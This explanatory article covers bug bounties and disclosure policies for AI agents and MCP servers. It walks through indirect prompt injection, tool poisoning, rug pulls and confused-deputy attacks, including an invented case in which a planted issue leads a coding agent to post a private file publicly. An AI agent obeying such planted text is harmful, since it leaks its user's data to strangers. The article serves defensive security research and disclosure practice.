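# Bug bounties and security tools for AI agents and MCP servers

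## What is a trust-model failure in an AI agent, and why is it hard to report as a bug?

A trust-model failure is a harm that arises because a system's design trusts a party, message or step that an attacker can control. It doesn't require a programming mistake, since every part can work as its maker intended and the system can still expose someone's private files to a stranger. AI agents are prone to these failures because they read web pages, emails and bug reports that anyone may have written, then act through tools that open files, query databases or send messages.

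An agent is a language model combined with software, called the harness, that lets it act through tools. The harness runs the model's tool calls and manages its permissions, approvals and output. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications find and use external tools and data. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, and its main attraction is that a user can connect one application to tools from many unrelated suppliers.

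Outsiders who find a security flaw in software usually report it through a bug bounty or an unpaid equivalent. Those channels developed around mistakes in a single product's code. A trust-model failure in an agent often involves several products, none of which is broken on its own, and the people who receive the report may not know what to do with it.

### How a bug bounty works

A bug bounty programme is a standing offer to pay outside researchers for valid reports of security flaws within a stated scope (the products and kinds of flaw it accepts). A vulnerability disclosure programme also publishes a channel and rules for reporting flaws, but it pays nothing. *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), required federal agencies to publish vulnerability disclosure policies and left bounties optional. CISA said that payment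 may attract people who would not otherwise look, but may also bring in more low-quality reports.

Disclosure policies also tend to cover more than bounties do. The directive gave agencies two years to bring every internet-accessible system into the scope of their disclosure policies. A bounty pays only for the types of flaw its funder chooses, in the systems its funder chooses.

Otherwise a report goes through much the same stages in both. The organisation first publishes its rules, which should include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows them. A researcher finds a flaw and describes it in enough technical detail for someone else to reproduce it. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British cybersecurity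 bodies, suggests that the organisation respond within a set time, such as two to three business days. The next stage is triage, in which incoming reports are sorted by validity, severity and owner.

Suppliers commonly rate a flaw's severity with CVSS, a scale from 0 to 10. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of publicly disclosed bounty reports, lists scores up to 3.9 as Low, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, and 9.0 or above as Critical. Bounty programmes usually pay more for a higher band, and some pay once they have confirmed the flaw, before they fix it. The supplier develops a fix and, in good practice, lets the researcher check it. It then obtains a CVE, a public identifier for the vulnerability, and publishes an advisory that names the affected products and versions, the root cause and the remedy. Customers then install the update. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*,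 from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the remedy as "ideally a software patch", though it allows for others.

### What happens in one MCP tool call

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client is the component of the AI application that connects to it. The server may run on the user's own machine or elsewhere on the internet. Local servers often use the STDIO transport, in which the client starts the server as a process and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. These are the text channels that an operating system gives every program.

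Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 version of the standard, uses a weather service as its example. The client first sends a `tools/list` request to find out which tools the server offers. For each tool, the server returns a name (`get_weather`), a description in ordinary language, and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the tool's arguments. Here the only argument is text containing a city name or zip code. The harness puts all this in the model's context, the text the model works from.

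The model reads the tool's entry alongside the user's question, selects the tool and fills in "New York" as the argument. The client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and that argument. The server runs its code and returns a line or two about temperature and cloud cover. The client adds the result to what is already in the model's context, and the model either answers the user or makes another call.

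So outsiders' text reaches the model at two points. The model reads the tool's description, written by the server's author, before any tool has run. It later reads the tool's result, which may contain text from anywhere the tool looked. Schemas can fix the form of the arguments and the result, but they don't limit what instructions a text field can contain. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to MCP systems, calls these fields together the "semantic attack surface". Anyone who can write into a field that the model reads can influence what the agent does without changing any code.

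### Three kinds of flaw

Bounties handle ordinary coding errors well. In such an error, a server or another program in the chain does something its author did not intend. Shen and colleagues cite CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in a client package named mcp-remote. During login, a malicious server could send a specially made web address that made the user's computer run commands. The flaw involved MCP but did not require a language model to misinterpret anything, and the maintainers of that one package could fix it.

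A semantic flaw is a failure in how an agent interprets text or assigns it authority, and it can occur without a coding error. For example, a model may treat a sentence in a downloaded document as an order from its user, even if the code of the harness and the server is good.

Semantic flaws and trust-model failures often occur together and are easy to confuse. If a model never mistook a stranger's words for its user's, the semantic flaws would be gone, but some trust-model failures would remain because they come from what the design allows each party to do. The most common attacks on agents exploit both kinds, in different proportions.

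In indirect prompt injection, an agent reads instructions hidden in content such as an email, a calendar entry or a file, and follows them as if they came from its user. Tool poisoning is indirect prompt injection placed in a tool's description or other metadata. The model reads these descriptions at the outset, so a poisoned one can affect its behaviour even if the tool is never called. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from a security laboratory at the Chinese technology company Tencent on its own scanner, adds that the model treats these descriptions as trusted context.

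A server's operator can also wait until a user has inspected the server, found its tools harmless and approved it, then change what a tool does or how its description reads. Researchers call this a rug pull. There are good reasons for MCP to let a server's list of tools change, and the client can fetch the new list whenever the server announces a change. The failure is treating the old approval as if it covered the new tool.

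One server's tools can interfere with another's, since the model sees the tools of all connected servers together. A tool description from one server can include advice on using a second server's tool, and the model may follow it. Tool names can also clash, because the Model Context Protocol standard asks for unique names only within a single server, so two servers may each offer a tool named `search`. The standard recommends that clients distinguish between such tools, for instance by adding a prefix to their names.

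The last of these attacks, the confused deputy, is much older than language models. A deputy is a program with legitimate authority, and an attacker who lacks that authority gets the program to use it for him. Security guidance from the Model Context Protocol project describes a version that involves no model. A proxy server connects many MCP clients to an outside service, using one fixed identity for all of them. Once a user has consented to the proxy's access, the service's login system leaves a cookie in the browser and skips the consent prompt next time. An attacker can register a new client with the proxy and send the user a link. If the user clicks it, the login system finds the old cookie and skips the prompt, and the attacker gets access the user never agreed to. This is a trust-model failure without a semantic flaw, because the design treats consent for one client as consent for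 another.

### An issue that leaks a private file

Suppose a small company keeps its source code and some internal notes in a private store, and runs a public issue tracker where anyone can report problems with its product. A developer there connects a coding agent to both. One MCP server lets the agent read issues and comment on them. Another lets it read the private files, using an access token that the harness holds. The developer asks the agent to read the new issues and reply to each.

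A stranger files an issue that looks like a routine crash report. Further down, it contains a request for any AI system reading it to include the contents of a particular private file in its reply. When the agent fetches the issue, this text enters the model's context near the developer's request. The model treats the stranger's request as part of its task and calls the file server to get the file. The harness supplies the token, and the server validates it and returns the file. The model then writes a comment containing the file's contents. The tracker publishes the comment, and the stranger reads it.

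Each of the agent's three permissions has a sound reason. The agent has to read issues to answer them, it needs the source code to work out why the product crashes, and the developer wanted it to post replies. The leak is possible only when the agent has all three permissions. If it couldn't read the public issues, the stranger couldn't reach it, without the token it would have no secrets to reveal, and without permission to comment it would have nowhere to post them. Somebody who reviews the permissions one at a time will approve each of them and miss the problem.

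The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The official Model Context Protocol blog (2026) uses the same phrase and notes that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so "the risk profile is a property of the session, not of any single server". A session here means a stretch of work with a particular set of tools. The protocol itself no longer has sessions, and in its July 2026 version each request is sent on its own (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the invented case, then, the issue server's operator would see permitted requests to read and comment, the file server's operator would see a permitted request with a valid token, and neither would see a leak in their logs.

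Both of the newer kinds of flaw are present here. The model's mistake about whose instructions to follow is the semantic flaw. The trust-model failure is the arrangement that lets a stranger's text steer a process which holds a private token and can also publish. A better model would make the mistake less often, but the arrangement would stay as it was. (The case is invented, but Shen and colleagues cite a real theft from private GitHub repositories that followed much the same course.)

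### Where the bounty procedure breaks down

The leak qualifies as a vulnerability under official definitions. CISA's 2020 directive states that vulnerabilities often occur "in the interactions between components and systems", as this one does. But a researcher who found the leak would still have trouble filing a report.

Someone has to take responsibility for the bug, but each party can give a reason why it should be someone else. The company that trained the model can say that no current model resists every injection, and that the harness controls what the model can access. The harness maker can say that the developer chose the connections. The two servers' maintainers can show that every request was valid, and the MCP project can point to its advice that a human should be able to refuse tool calls. All of these answers are partly right. The harness maker is probably the best party to take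 responsibility, because only its software handles both the stranger's text and the token. But it can still decline the report if its scope covers only errors in its own code.

When a security problem involves many parties, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can organise a joint response. This works most easily when several suppliers ship the same faulty component and each can repair its own copy, but the coding agent's case has no faulty component to repair. Even within the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project, reporters may need help finding the right maintainer. The project's Security Interest Group exists partly to provide that help and to pass security topics to the group responsible for them.

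A triager also expects the steps in a report to reproduce the result it describes. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same issue text may succeed in one run and fail in the next. If an injection works one time in five and attempts are independent, a triager who tries it five times has about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of seeing no leak, and may well close the report as impossible to reproduce. With twenty attempts, the chance falls to about 1 percent. Yang and colleagues treat a model's resistance to manipulation as a statistical question of how often it fails and under which variations, and they note that weaknesses in an agent's behaviour appear only at run time. A useful report would therefore state the success rate, the number of runs, and the exact model and harness settings. The bounty programme would also need a rule for what success rate is high enough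 to count, which a traditional bounty has no reason to have.

A coding error contradicts the documentation, or at least the plain purpose of the program. It is harder to identify what the leaking agent contradicted. Its user told it to deal with the issues, and issues legitimately contain instructions, such as steps to reproduce a crash. No specification defines which requests in an issue the agent should act on. According to Shen and colleagues, MCP does not enforce any boundary between instructions and data. The rug pull raises a similar difficulty. The Security Interest Group still has on its agenda whether a change to an approved tool is a matter of versioning, a reason to ask for approval again, or a security event. Until that is settled, a researcher who reports such a change cannot easily show that anybody broke a rule.

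Severity scores may make matters worse. *SkillVetBench* (2026), a benchmark for the risks of agent skills (packaged capabilities that users add to an agent), reports average CVSS scores of 4.16 for command injection, 3.57 for prompt injection and 1.84 for data exposure. The last two fall in the Low band. It attributes the data-exposure score to the threat running through instructions, along paths that static scoring cannot model. These figures are suggestive at most, because skills are not MCP servers and the paper promotes a rival method in which a language model judges the risk. Still, if rewards follow the score, a researcher who finds a leak like the one in the example could earn less than one who finds a routine injection bug.

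The failure in this example also has no neat patch. The developer could take away the token or the right to comment, and lose part of what she wanted the agent for. The harness could ask her to approve every comment, which would work as long as she reads them properly. It could also block outward communication once private data has entered the session, a rule that the Model Context Protocol blog says a policy engine might enforce. The same post warns that the labels servers attach to their own tools are only hints, and that anyone who needs a guarantee against leaks should look to network controls or sandboxing (running the agent in a confined environment). CISA's guide accepts configuration changes and extra controls as remedies, so the lack of a neat patch is not a reason to reject a report. It does make the report awkward to close and publish, because an advisory should list affected versions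 and every product in the example may be fully up to date.

Some trust-model failures are easier to report. To fix the proxy with the old cookie, the Model Context Protocol guidance requires the proxy to record and check consent separately for each client. This failure has an owner and a written rule to test against, both of which the issue-tracker leak lacks, so a bounty program could handle it much like a coding error.

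## How many AI companies accept reports of AI-specific flaws?

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that only 18 percent mentioned AI risks in their disclosure policies, and 36 percent had no public channel for reporting any kind of security flaw.

The three University of Edinburgh researchers knew of no earlier systematic study of how such policies treat AI flaws. They posted their study in September 2025, revised it in January 2026, and presented it at that year's USENIX Security Symposium as *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. The title comes from the wording of one of Google's policies.

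### How the researchers chose and read the policies

The researchers identified AI companies from nine Gartner product lists rather than from companies' own descriptions, because many companies use "AI" as a marketing word. Gartner is a market research firm whose clients consult the lists when deciding what to buy. The lists ranged from model providers and code assistants to data-science platforms. The researchers counted each company once, under its most central product, even if it appeared on several lists.

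This choice excludes firms that barely use AI and includes the largest vendors, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, but it also tilts the sample towards established businesses. The researchers' preliminary look at smaller vendors suggested that they had not yet written rules for AI flaws. Many MCP servers come from individuals or small open-source projects that would not appear on a Gartner list, so the 18 percent figure is probably too high for makers of agent tools as a whole.

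For each company, the researchers searched the main bounty platforms, a directory of security.txt files (standard website files that explain how to report flaws) and search engines, then checked the company's own site. They found nothing for 96 companies, not even an email address for security reports. They gathered 168 policies from the rest and split each into up to 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and legal protection, using a scheme adapted from earlier work on conventional disclosure policies.

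Forty-eight companies mentioned AI flaws. The researchers split the relevant passages into 422 short units of one idea each and labelled them by theme. Two researchers separately labelled the same random sample of 100 units, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, so the labels don't seem to depend much on who applied them. One researcher then labelled the rest. The team also compared old versions of the policies, using the Internet Archive and the platforms' change logs, and found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025.

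### Who has a channel at all

About 40 percent of the companies ran a bug bounty, and 16 percent ran an unpaid disclosure programme. Another 21 companies, or 8 percent, offered only an email address or similar contact. Ten of the bounties were private, so only invited researchers could see their scope, and some of these may accept reports of AI flaws.

Model providers did much better than the rest. Only 8 percent had no channel, and 48 percent mentioned AI flaws or put AI products in scope. Among data-science and machine-learning platforms, 68 percent had no channel. Piao and colleagues suggest that outsiders may find those platforms' products harder to reach and attack than a chatbot on the open internet, which would make the gap less alarming.

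The 18 percent is a share of all 264 companies. Of the 168 that had a policy to read, 29 percent mentioned AI. A company that doesn't mention AI can still accept reports of AI flaws under its general terms, but a researcher has no way of knowing this beforehand. For example, the policy of Cursor, which makes a coding agent, did not mention AI flaws, but the company has patched one that let an attacker use prompt injection to run arbitrary code through the agent.

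### Which flaws vendors accept

A company whose policy mentions AI may still exclude the flaw a researcher has found. Piao and colleagues counted 140 instances in which a policy listed a type of AI flaw as in or out of scope. The table gives the counts for nine of these types.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
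| Authorisation failures | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (corrupting training data) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Supply-chain flaws | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model past its maker's rules) | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

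These shares cover only vendors whose policies name the flaw. The ten that accept prompt injection make up 71 percent of the 14 that take a position on it, but less than 4 percent of the whole sample. With counts this small, the percentages are also fragile: one more vendor accepting hallucinations would lift that rate from 14 to 25 percent. (The paper gives slightly different rates in places, such as 17 percent for hallucinations and 42 percent for harmful output, so the raw counts are the safer guide.)

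Whether a policy accepts a flaw seems to depend a good deal on what the flaw is called. Policies accepted 29 of 32 flaws described by the security goal that an attacker defeats, such as control over who can read data. They accepted 40 of 58 flaws named for the technique used against the model, and 25 of 50 flaws in what the product generates, such as false or offensive text.

The issue-tracker leak begins with a prompt injection and ends with a stranger reading a private file, so how a researcher labels it can affect whether a vendor accepts the report. No vendor in the sample excluded unauthorised access to data, but four of the 14 vendors with a stated position would rule out a report titled "prompt injection". A report of unauthorised access may still be rejected, because vendors that promise to accept data-access flaws often mean one customer reading another's records on the vendor's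 own servers, and in the leak the file server received a valid token.

The table has no separate row for MCP or for a chain of individually permitted steps. Tool poisoning could fall under prompt injection or supply-chain flaws, depending on who reads the report, and a confused deputy would probably count as an authorisation failure. The study therefore can't show how many vendors would accept a trust-model failure as such.

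### Why vendors exclude them

Eight vendors excluded AI flaws for lack of demonstrable impact, and seven because the supposed attack was expected model behavior. Five said nobody could reproduce the results, four considered the risk low, and two said they had no way to patch the flaw. Meta, for example, excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced", and OpenAI excluded those that "cannot be fixed directly". The issue-tracker leak would raise much the same difficulties at triage.

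Some of the reasons for rejecting these reports fit chatbots better than agents. Google rejected jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a fair argument when a user gets a chatbot to write something rude, since only that user reads it. It doesn't apply to indirect prompt injection, where the attacker and the victim are different people.

One of the more welcoming vendors had a rule better suited to agents. It accepted certain AI flaws only when an attacker could use the model's output to change the state of a victim's account or data. That would cover an agent tricked into deleting files or sending money, but read literally, it might not cover one tricked into revealing a file, because the file doesn't change.

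### Supporters, silent vendors and refusers

Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 companies into three profiles, which they called proactive, silent and restrictive.

The proactive group has 46 companies. Nine, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Hugging Face, actively encouraged AI reports, and most of them described the eligible flaws or gave examples. Some ran a separate channel for AI flaws or published a severity scale for them. Another 29, among them Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, added AI products or flaw types to their ordinary rules with little explanation. The remaining eight excluded AI issues from their reward programmes and directed researchers to an unpaid form or email address. OpenAI was one of these eight at the time of the study. In March 2026 it announced a separate bounty for safety and abuse risks (OpenAI, 2026), which covers scenarios including third-party prompt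 injection, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

The largest group, 115 companies, had a channel for reporting flaws but no AI-specific rules. Of these, 49 used a bounty platform whose submission form already included categories for language-model flaws. A researcher could select "prompt injection" on the form without knowing whether the company would consider the report.

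The label "restrictive" is a little misleading. It covers 103 companies, but 96 of them had no channel for any flaw, and only seven expressly refused AI reports. Tripadvisor was one of the seven. Nubank, a Brazilian bank, described its own exclusion as temporary. Outright refusal was therefore rare, and a researcher with an AI flaw was far more likely to find no rule at all. (The 46 proactive companies and the seven refusers add up to 53, five more than the 48 that the paper counts as mentioning AI. The difference is too small to affect the overall picture.)

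In a survey by Bugcrowd (2026), 65 percent of hackers said they had at some point not reported a flaw because they had no clear way to do so. That figure covers flaws of every kind, not just AI-specific ones, and Bugcrowd has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells reporting channels through its bounty platform.

### Legal protection and pay

Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67 percent included a safe harbour, compared with 18 percent of the others. This difference is more likely to come from experienced security teams writing both kinds of clause than from AI rules making companies more generous to researchers. The policies that mention AI are fuller in almost every respect. For instance, 65 percent of them commit to a response time, compared with 31 percent of the rest.

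The percentages imply that about 54 of the 264 companies, or one in five, offered a safe harbour. A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so someone testing an agent across a model, a harness and two servers may need four of them, and is unlikely to get them all at these rates.

Advertised rewards are less discouraging. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties with public reward information that applied to AI flaws. Twenty used the same price list for AI and conventional flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None of the nine paid more for AI flaws than its top reward for conventional flaws. Adobe, for example, prices AI flaws separately and has advertised an "AI bonus tier" worth up to $15,000 for critical flaws in AI features.

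So vendors that pay for AI flaws generally do not offer less for them than for other flaws, though low severity scores could still reduce the reward.

### Do policies trail research?

The earliest AI-related change the researchers found was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Changes stayed rare until 2023, when seven companies made them. At least twenty companies made changes in 2024, and more than fifteen did in the first eight months of 2025. Seven of the companies in the 2025 group were addressing AI flaws for the first time. Over half of the 205 changes concerned which products and flaws were in scope.

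Piao and colleagues compared this history with 320 incidents involving the vendors whose policies mention AI, drawn from a public database of AI incidents. They also compared it with 260 articles on attacks against AI from four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024.

Model extraction is the paper's clearest example of delay. Academics published the first such attack in 2016, and Google and Microsoft became the first vendors to put it expressly in scope in 2023. AI mentions in policies were also concentrated later than incidents and articles. The years 2023 and 2024 account for 70 percent of the policy mentions, compared with about 45 percent of the incidents and 46 percent of the articles.

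The paper reports a much shorter delay for prompt injection, but the evidence is weak. It states that Asana, a maker of project-management software, began accepting reports of prompt injection in 2020, in June according to one passage and March according to another. Both dates look doubtful, because Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" only in September 2022.

The comparison shows fairly well that vendors wrote rules for AI flaws after researchers had described them. This is a limited finding, since companies can hardly write rules for an attack nobody has described. It would be more useful to know how long they took, but the paper offers only one good case and a general impression. It also records when a policy named a flaw, and the company may have begun accepting reports of that flaw well before then. The researchers claim less precision for this part of the study than for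 their counts.

The incident records are a poor guide to agent security. Of the 320 incidents, 26 percent involved discrimination or toxic content, 15 percent misinformation and 11 percent breaches of privacy. The database depends on journalists and public submissions, which favour visible failures, so a leak that a company quietly fixes in its agent will not appear there.

### Counts from the bounty platforms

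The Edinburgh data end in August 2025, nine months after MCP appeared. More recent figures come mainly from companies that run bug bounties for other companies and earn more when those customers add AI to their programmes.

HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) counted 1,121 programmes "with AI in scope or with a valid AI report" in the year to June 2025, up 270 percent. That is at most 57 percent of its more than 1,950 customer programmes. Edinburgh's figure for companies with a policy was much lower, at 29 percent, but HackerOne also counted programmes that had accepted a single AI report, even if their rules never mentioned AI. In its press release, HackerOne left out this condition and described all 1,121 programmes as having AI in scope.

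A year later, in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said that the number of programmes with AI assets in scope had doubled over two years, but she didn't give the number. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim. A 270 percent rise to 1,121 implies about 300 programmes the year before, and doubling that would give about 600 in 2026, fewer than HackerOne had already announced for 2025. The most likely explanation is that Sprague counted only programmes that list AI assets in their scope. If so, her lower growth figure is the better guide to how many companies accept reports of AI-specific flaws.

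The report counts raise the same problem. HackerOne's 2025 edition put the one-year increase in valid AI reports at 210 percent, while HackerOne (2026) puts the two-year increase at 222 percent. If both figures start from the same base, the number grew by only about 4 percent in the second year, so either growth nearly stopped or the definition changed. Synack (2026), a security-testing company, reports that its AI and language-model testing assignments rose by 120 percent in 2025. It again gives no total, and the figure comes from a press release that also promotes its AI testing product.

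None of these figures separates MCP or agents from other uses of AI. HackerOne did ask researchers about MCP in its 2025 survey, and 21 percent said they were developing skills specific to it, compared with 82 percent for prompt injection.

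## What do the largest AI developers pay for, and what do they exclude?

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta all pay outsiders for reporting at least some attacks that make an AI agent act against its user. The companies' rules differ on how often an attack must work, whose software outsiders may test, and what happens when the company already knows about the weakness.

Each company runs more than one programme, so researchers must first find the right one. OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for harms that don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability, and kept its older security bounty for those that do. OpenAI staff can move reports between the two. Google launched a separate programme for its AI products in October 2025 (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer version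 of Copilot. Anthropic has a public bounty, whose current rules date from 7 May 2026. On the same day, it closed its unpaid disclosure programme and redirected researchers to the bounty (Anthropic, 2026).

Meta's most relevant programme is for Muse, a personal agent that reads a user's email and works on a cloud computer reserved for that user. Meta first ran an invitation-only bounty for researchers, then opened it to everyone on the day Muse launched (Sheasha, 2026, *How We Built Safety Into Muse*).

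| Programme and date of rules | Agent flaws accepted | MCP named | Main exclusions | Proof required | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Hijacks by third-party text, leaks of user data, other harmful actions | Yes | Jailbreaks; policy bypasses without demonstrable harm | Hijack works at least 50% of the time | None stated |
| Google AI programme, October 2025, as reported by SecurityWeek | Changes to a victim's account or data; data leaks | Not in SecurityWeek's account | Jailbreaks, alignment issues, and prompt injection as a content problem | An attack that harms a victim | $20,000 before bonuses |
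| Microsoft Copilot bounty, revised April 2026 | Manipulated model output, data disclosure and code injection, at moderate severity or above | No | Injection that affects only the attacker; patterns under broad mitigation | Reproducible on the latest version | $30,000 |
| Anthropic bug bounty, May 2026 | Flaws in infrastructure and code, including permission prompts | No | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | Reproducible steps and a working demonstration | None stated |
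| Meta's Muse bounty, September 2026, from Sheasha | Prompt injection that affects a user; flaws in the system around the agent | Not in Meta's general rules | Under the general rules, social engineering and most third-party apps | For prompt injection, a successful attack | $300,000 |

Digital Applied, a vendor's blog, reports that OpenAI's security bounty pays up to $100,000 and that OpenAI sets its safety rewards case by case. Anthropic pays for jailbreaks through separate programmes. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers "universal" jailbreaks, which work whatever the user asks for, and *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for them. These programmes test whether a model will give out dangerous information, which has little to do with the tools an agent can use.

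### Which prompt injections count at Google

SecurityWeek reported that Google's AI programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, but covers any attack that changes a victim's account or data, or that leaks sensitive information without the user's approval. An attacker who hijacks an agent through indirect prompt injection can do both.

According to the news story *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, the attacks Google rewards include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and another that summarises all of a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker. The exclusion therefore seems to cover injections that only change what a model writes, which would explain most of the apparent contradiction. Google considers a reward programme the wrong way to handle content problems, and asks people to report them through the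 feedback tools in its products.

The March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* was more explicit about what qualified. Google then accepted prompt injections that the victim could not see and that changed the victim's account or assets. It also accepted injections into any tool whose response was used to make decisions that directly affected victims, which nearly describes an attack through MCP. It refused reports of someone getting false or offensive text in their own session.

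The October 2025 rules list data theft separately, so they also cover an agent that reveals a file without changing anything. The issue-tracker leak would probably qualify today if the agent were Google's and the researcher reported the leak as data theft.

Google bases its rewards on both the product and the harm. It pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as the Gemini app, and up to $15,000 for the same attack through a standard product such as Jules, its coding agent. It pays up to $15,000 for data theft through either kind of product. Bonuses for a well-written or novel report can raise a single reward to $30,000, according to the announcement quoted in VPNHub's *Google launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program*.

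### An attack that works 8 percent of the time

OpenAI accepts a report of a hijack only if the attacker's text takes over the agent "reliably", which it defines as at least 50 percent of the time. This excludes an attack that succeeds in 8 percent of attempts, even though an attacker can try more than once.

Each attempt fails with probability 0.92. If attempts are independent, the probability that all 30 fail is 0.92³⁰, or about 8 percent, so the attacker has about a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. That chance passes 50 percent at the ninth attempt.

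Attempts on the same person may not be independent. Whatever blocks the text once may block it every time, and somebody may notice the tenth strange email, so the real figure for a single victim could be well below 92 percent. An attacker who doesn't care which victim he gets has an easier task. If he sends one message to each of a thousand people whose agents read their mail, and the average success rate is 8 percent, he can expect to hijack about 80 agents, whether or not the attempts are independent.

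OpenAI gives no reason for the bar in its announcement beyond the word "reliably", but there are good practical reasons for one. It spares triagers repeated runs and lets engineers tell more quickly whether they have fixed the flaw. If engineers change the harness and want less than a 5 percent chance of mistaking an unfixed attack for a fixed one, they need five failures in a row for an attack that used to work half the time (0.5⁵ is about 3 percent). For the 8 percent attack, they need 36. The extra runs add up when hundreds of reports are waiting, particularly if each run requires setting up accounts and tools again.

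A 50 percent threshold is still high for attacks that take several steps. If an agent has to make two mistakes in a row and has a 70 percent chance of making each, the attack works 49 percent of the time and falls below the threshold. OpenAI does not specify a number of runs, so chance also affects borderline results. An attack with a true success rate of exactly 50 percent has about a 38 percent chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten runs. A researcher with a borderline result would benefit from submitting far more than ten runs.

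Google's older rules instead paid less for less probable attacks. A high-impact attack was worth up to $13,337 if its probability was high and $1,337 if it was low. Google's assessment of probability covered obstacles such as needing access to the victim's device, and the chance that the victim would notice, but not how often a model falls for the attack. A programme could similarly reduce the reward for an attack that works 8 percent of the time and still receive reports of it.

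### When the company already knows about the pattern

Microsoft generally pays nothing for "vulnerability patterns or categories for which Microsoft is actively investigating broad mitigations". This rule matters more for agents than for ordinary software because agents' weaknesses tend to come in classes.

Suppose a researcher shows that an assistant obeys instructions hidden in web pages, and its maker starts looking for a general fix. Over the next month, other researchers get the same result with a shared document, a calendar entry and a tool's output. Under a rule like Microsoft's, the company can decline to pay for any of these later reports, even though the first report didn't mention these routes and attackers can still use them.

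Microsoft has a fair argument for this exclusion. If one change will block every variant of an attack, paying for each variant rewards people for rewording a known attack, and patching each one wastes engineers' time. But the exclusion applies as soon as an investigation begins, and the investigation may take a long time or end without a fix. The page also doesn't list the patterns under investigation, so a researcher can spend weeks on one of them without knowing. The more general a report is, the more easily Microsoft can treat later findings as part of a category it already knows, so a researcher who discovers a whole class of attacks and plans to submit more reports has some reason to describe one narrow case and keep the general argument to herself.

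Microsoft reviews submissions case by case, and a report that doesn't qualify under the Copilot rules may still earn an award under the company's standard policy.

Anthropic has a similar rule but tells researchers where it applies. Claude Code, its coding agent, asks the user for permission before running certain commands, and Anthropic is working on a broad fix for flaws that bypass this prompt. It still welcomes reports of these flaws, but will probably close a report as a duplicate if the planned fix would cover it. A bypass that the fix would not stop remains eligible. Anthropic also pays a single bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause. Meta likewise pays the first person to report an issue, but its general rules allow a reward for a later report showing that the flaw remains or is worse than Meta thought.

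These rules are especially likely to apply to trust-model failures, because one design decision usually affects every product and connection that shares it. A company can reasonably call all the resulting harms one known problem, even before deciding how to respond.

### Other companies' servers

OpenAI requires anyone testing for MCP risks to follow the terms of service of any third parties involved. Researchers can meet this condition by writing their own MCP server and connecting it to their own account. They can then test whether a poisoned tool description can hijack the agent, or whether the agent detects when a tool changes after approval.

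The combinations that people use in practice are harder to test. To reproduce the issue-tracker leak with commercial services, a researcher would need to comply with the terms of both the tracker and the file store, and either company may forbid security testing. The condition is understandable, since OpenAI can hardly waive another company's terms, but it means that the programme that names MCP is easiest to use for attacks that don't require a third party's MCP server.

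The other companies are no more generous when a vulnerability involves a third party. Anthropic pays $100, at its discretion, for a vulnerability that a third party fixes with Anthropic's coordination. Meta's general rules allow researchers to study most outside apps only by watching the data sent to and from their own device, unless the app's owner has authorised more. Meta generally pays for such findings only if they may affect more than 200,000 Facebook users. It wrote these conditions for apps connected to its social networks. They would suit Muse badly, because a leak from one person's email can be serious even if nobody else is at risk.

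Microsoft accepts flaws in third-party components that are part of the Copilot service, but excludes flaws in applications that users create and flaws that depend on a user's configuration. It ran its bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, only from 17 February to 18 March 2026, for participants in a hacking event, and ruled out any agent that a user had built with an insecure design. That rule would exclude many trust-model failures, because the danger comes from the tools and permissions that somebody chose to combine.

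### When the user clicked "allow"

Companies also have to decide who is responsible for what an agent does with the user's permission. Claude Code has a mode that accepts all file edits automatically. Anthropic notes that in this mode the agent can change any file in its working folder, and that other software may then execute that file. Anthropic holds the user who turned the mode on responsible for the result and will not treat it as a vulnerability. Claude Code also asks users whether they trust a new folder, and separately asks them to approve MCP servers that come with a project.

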